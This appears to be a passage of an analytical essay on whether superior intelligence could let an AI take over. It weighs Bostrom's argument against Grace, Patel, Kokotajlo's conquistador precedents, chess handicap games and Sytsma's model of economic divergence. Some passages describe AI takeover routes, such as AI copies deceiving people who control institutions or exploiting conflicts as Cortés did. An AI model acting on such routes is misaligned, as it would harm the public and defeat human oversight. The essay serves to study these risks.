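*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists six skills that would matter most: improving its own intelligence, planning, persuading people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Bostrom calls such a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A system that good at making money would clearly become rich, so the fourth step is fairly safe to assume once the system has the skills. The third step and the speed of the process are more doubtful.

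The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, disputes the first premise. He points out that brain size grew much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. An AI might therefore have little control over people, just as an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but little control over it.

### Power that comes from other people

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes almost entirely from other people's intelligence.

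If this is right, someone twice as clever as everybody else earns more and buys a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, rather than getting technology that is twice as good. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

A person's share also depends on whether others will employ them, pay them, listen to them and let them own things. An AI may have none of these advantages, and its wages may go to its owner. Grace sees no reason to assume that a lead in intelligence will eventually outweigh a shortage of everything else. She also notes that the argument for AI takeover would apply to corporations, which seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep corporations under control.

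Patel argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that lead many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, not because he can outthink everyone else. Patel supports this with Garett Jones's comparison of national and individual IQ. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in the ordinary way, rather than a single AI to outwit the world.

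A reader commenting on Patel's essay suggests that AI could supply the cooperation itself. Thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals, and each could combine a physicist's understanding of technology with a politician's understanding of people. Grace partly agrees. She thinks AI systems are probably better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating, and that AI with the combined ability of a million human civilizations could probably take over.

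Copies could therefore replace a large workforce, which makes the von Neumann example much less persuasive. They would still need chips and electricity, and they may share the same blind spots, as the two agents running Anthropic's shop did. Courts, banks and armies would not obey the copies just because the copies agreed with each other. The copies would need to persuade or deceive the people who control those institutions, or become productive enough to do without the institutions. Patel's argument is strongest while people still control what an AI needs.

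### Small armies and large empires

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquests from the early 16th century to argue that a fairly small lead in technology and experience can be enough for a small group to take over a much larger one. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers and conquered it, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, but in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that reading more history did not change his overall opinion.

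Spaniards made up about 1% of the force with which Cortés made his final assault in 1521. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* counts about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors on his side, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The city of Tlaxcala had been considering rebellion before it joined Cortés, and the Incas had just fought a civil war when Pizarro arrived. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall gives much of the credit for the conquests to such divisions and to disease.

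Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which helped cause the civil war. By some estimates it killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Kokotajlo replies that an empire with a tenth of its people would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that disease did not help Albuquerque. But an epidemic that kills rulers, commanders and farmers can weaken a state much more than the loss of population alone would. Albuquerque had local help too, and he took ports rather than large inland empires.

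All three cases are also successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with several hundred men and weapons much like those of Cortés. Four of the men who marched inland eventually reached Mexico. A fair estimate of what a small force can do has to include failures like this one and Albuquerque's failed attempt to take Aden in 1513.

Cortés needed allies to win, but that doesn't make the case reassuring. He started with very little and gained an army by exploiting other people's quarrels. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled the whole region. An AI might likewise offer useful help to one side of a conflict and end up with more power than either side. The conquests show what a small group can do with some advantages, in this case steel, horses, ships, immunity to smallpox and a state that could send more men. They don't show how much cognitive ability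 is worth, because the Spanish weren't more intelligent than the Aztecs.

### Giving away a knight or a queen

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight 3 and a queen 9, and each side starts with 39 points besides its king. A player who gives up a knight starts with 8% less material, and one who gives up a queen starts with 23% less.

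Chess programs beat grandmasters with small handicaps before they could do so with larger ones. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2½ to 1½ in four games where he received advantages such as an extra pawn or several free moves. In 2020 Komodo played without a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1.

Developers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, to start without a knight or without a queen. At blitz, with only a few minutes for the whole game, the knight version has regularly beaten grandmasters. The queen version can beat strong amateurs at that speed, but grandmasters should normally win with an extra queen. Slower games help the human because they leave more time to avoid mistakes and exchange pieces. After each side has exchanged its queen and both rooks, a material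 lead of 39 points to 36 becomes 20 to 17, and the extra knight is easier to use.

The amount of material that skill can replace therefore depends on the opponent, the time limit and the kind of skill. An ordinary chess program assumes that its opponent will reply well, so it rates its chances as poor when it is a queen down. A program built for handicaps does better if it is designed to allow for mistakes and keep the position complicated.

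Chess probably overstates what intelligence can do elsewhere. The weaker player can't call for help, change the rules, refuse to continue or buy more pieces. Both players are always allowed to move, which is like having guaranteed market access, and a chess program can practise from the same starting position millions of times. Patel similarly objects that Go and Diplomacy isolate strategic reasoning from the other sources of power.

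The handicaps are also small compared with those in real conflicts. Even without its queen, the program has 77% of its opponent's material, whereas the forecaster with less money in the first section had 0.01% of the other's funds. However, chess may understate the value of intelligence in one respect, because players cannot invent new pieces.

### A model of two competing economies

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models a leading and a following economy that both have artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do any job a person can. Four gaps separate them:

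- technology, or how good each side's AI is
- deployment, or how much work the AI does across the economy
- hardware, or how much AI the available chips, data centres and energy can run
- other capital, such as factories and machines

Better AI is worth using more widely. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI and raises income, which pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower narrows the gap by copying the leader and building its own hardware. An early lead becomes what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage if the gains from wider use outweigh the follower's progress in catching up.

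With plenty of hardware, two equations describe the gaps in technology (T) and deployment (D) after the initial head start ends:

change in T per year = −aT + bD

change in D per year = −cD + qT

Here a and c are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps fade, b is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and q is how strongly better technology widens use. If both gaps fade on their own, the lead grows when b × q is greater than a × c. If AI improves itself fast enough, a becomes negative, and the technology gap grows even without the effect of deployment.

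Suppose the leader's AI is 22% better than the follower's and contributes to 22% more effective labour per person, and both gaps would fade at 20% a year on their own. If other capital adjusts quickly, the leader starts with about 1.5 times the follower's income per person.

| Strength of each reinforcing effect (b and q) | Leader's income relative to the follower's after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 times |
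| 0.2 | 1.5 times |
| 0.3 | 19 times |

A modest difference in the feedback therefore determines whether the same technical lead disappears or becomes overwhelming. Slow investment in factories delays the result but doesn't reverse it when hardware is plentiful.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, because AI that nobody can run earns no income and provides no experience. But the leader can spend its higher income on chips, which can preserve a lead that better ideas alone would not. If the technology and hardware gaps both fade at 20% a year, doubling the rate at which extra income widens the hardware gap, from 0.05 to 0.1, lowers the value of b needed for a lasting lead from 0.6 to 0.2.

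Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The gap tended to close in only 20% to 24% of runs, depending on how long the head start lasted and how fast capital adjusted. About half of the runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years.

These shares depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The yearly rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks on its own was drawn from between −0.30 and +0.50, so about 62% of the draws assumed that a technical lead grows on its own, which almost guarantees divergence. The upper limit rests partly on rough guesses about how much faster AI would improve its own software and how much of the gain rivals would fail to copy. Among the roughly 1,500 runs without this effect, a little over half converged and only 82 reached a 100-fold gap. In nearly all of those 82, reinvestment in hardware sustained the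 lead.

The model also keeps the strength of each effect constant. Sytsma notes that if the follower's efforts to catch up grew with the gap, the lead could settle at a large but finite size. The model leaves out alliances and other political responses, and a rich country can't necessarily make a poorer one obey. But the model shows that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on an AI improving itself within days. A slower process could have a similar economic result if the leader kept turning its gains into hardware that others couldn't match.

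### Ideas and computing power in AI companies

AI companies already compete for both ideas and hardware. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025. Much of this pays for data centres and chips, which also serve customers outside frontier AI research.

Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years in 2025. Even at that pay, a thousand people would cost about $62.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of the four companies' planned capital spending. The offer also makes sense because researchers add more value when they have more hardware to improve. Making $50 billion of computing power 1% more useful adds $500 million of value, while the same improvement to a $5 million cluster adds $50,000.

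Money alone wasn't enough for Meta. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers despite its enormous computing budget, and it then made very large pay offers to AI researchers. A strong reputation can also attract capital. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024 for a new company that had no product. But he had built much of his reputation at Google and OpenAI, using their computers, so his case doesn't show that talent can attract such sums without earlier access to capital.

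Open models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how fast a technical lead disappears. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported that its open MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of AI capability. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The 12-point gap suggests that the leading closed models are still enough better to be worth paying for, though it doesn't translate directly into months.

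A short lag would mean that knowing how to build a good model gives only a brief advantage. Capital would still matter, because Xiaomi is itself a large company and users need chips to run even a free model. Researchers also need chips to test ideas. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training of released models. An outsider with an equally good idea may therefore be unable to test it.

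### When money can buy the thinking

Today rich people can try to hire talented people, but they often can't tell who is talented or get them to care about the task. Rudolf Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that AI would remove much of this difficulty. Rich people could buy as much skilled work as they wanted, while people who now rise through talent alone would have less to offer. He worries that wealth and power would then stay with whoever already had them.

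Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if AI and robots can fully replace workers, nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of capital. Wealth would then become more concentrated if the rich save a larger share of their income than others and have access to better investments.

Sytsma's model shows how this could happen without wages falling. Suppose workers receive 70% of income, and the economy adds nine AI workers for each human, each as productive as a human. If other capital also grows tenfold, output rises tenfold and human wages stay the same, but those wages make up 7% of income, while the owners of the AI receive 63%. If other capital doesn't grow, output rises about fivefold and human wages halve.

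An unusually able person could still earn more than an average one in this economy. But nobody would pay her more than the price of AI that did the same work, and that price would fall as computing became cheaper. Her own ability would therefore give her less and less advantage, even though cognitive ability would remain valuable to whoever bought it.

One objection is that AI may never replace people in every task. Customers may prefer a human teacher or nurse, and the remaining human work could become better paid as everything else gets cheaper. This protects wages only if such jobs remain numerous and AI doesn't push too many other workers into them. In Kording and Marinescu's model, AI does push too many workers into the remaining jobs.

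Another objection is that the owners of AI may not keep much of the gain. If many companies offer equally good systems, competition will lower prices and pass the benefit to customers, as it did with the shared trading signal. The largest profits may then go to the owners of things AI can't easily multiply, such as land, energy or a trusted brand. This changes which owners become rich, but does little to help people whose only asset is their own ability.

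Property also depends on governments, which can tax capital or spread its ownership. Trammell and Patel favour taxing it, preferably with international cooperation so that capital can't move abroad to avoid the tax. Laine is less confident that governments would protect people whose work they no longer needed, because states now depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and skilled labour. Voters could still insist on redistribution while they held political power, even if their labour had lost most of its value.
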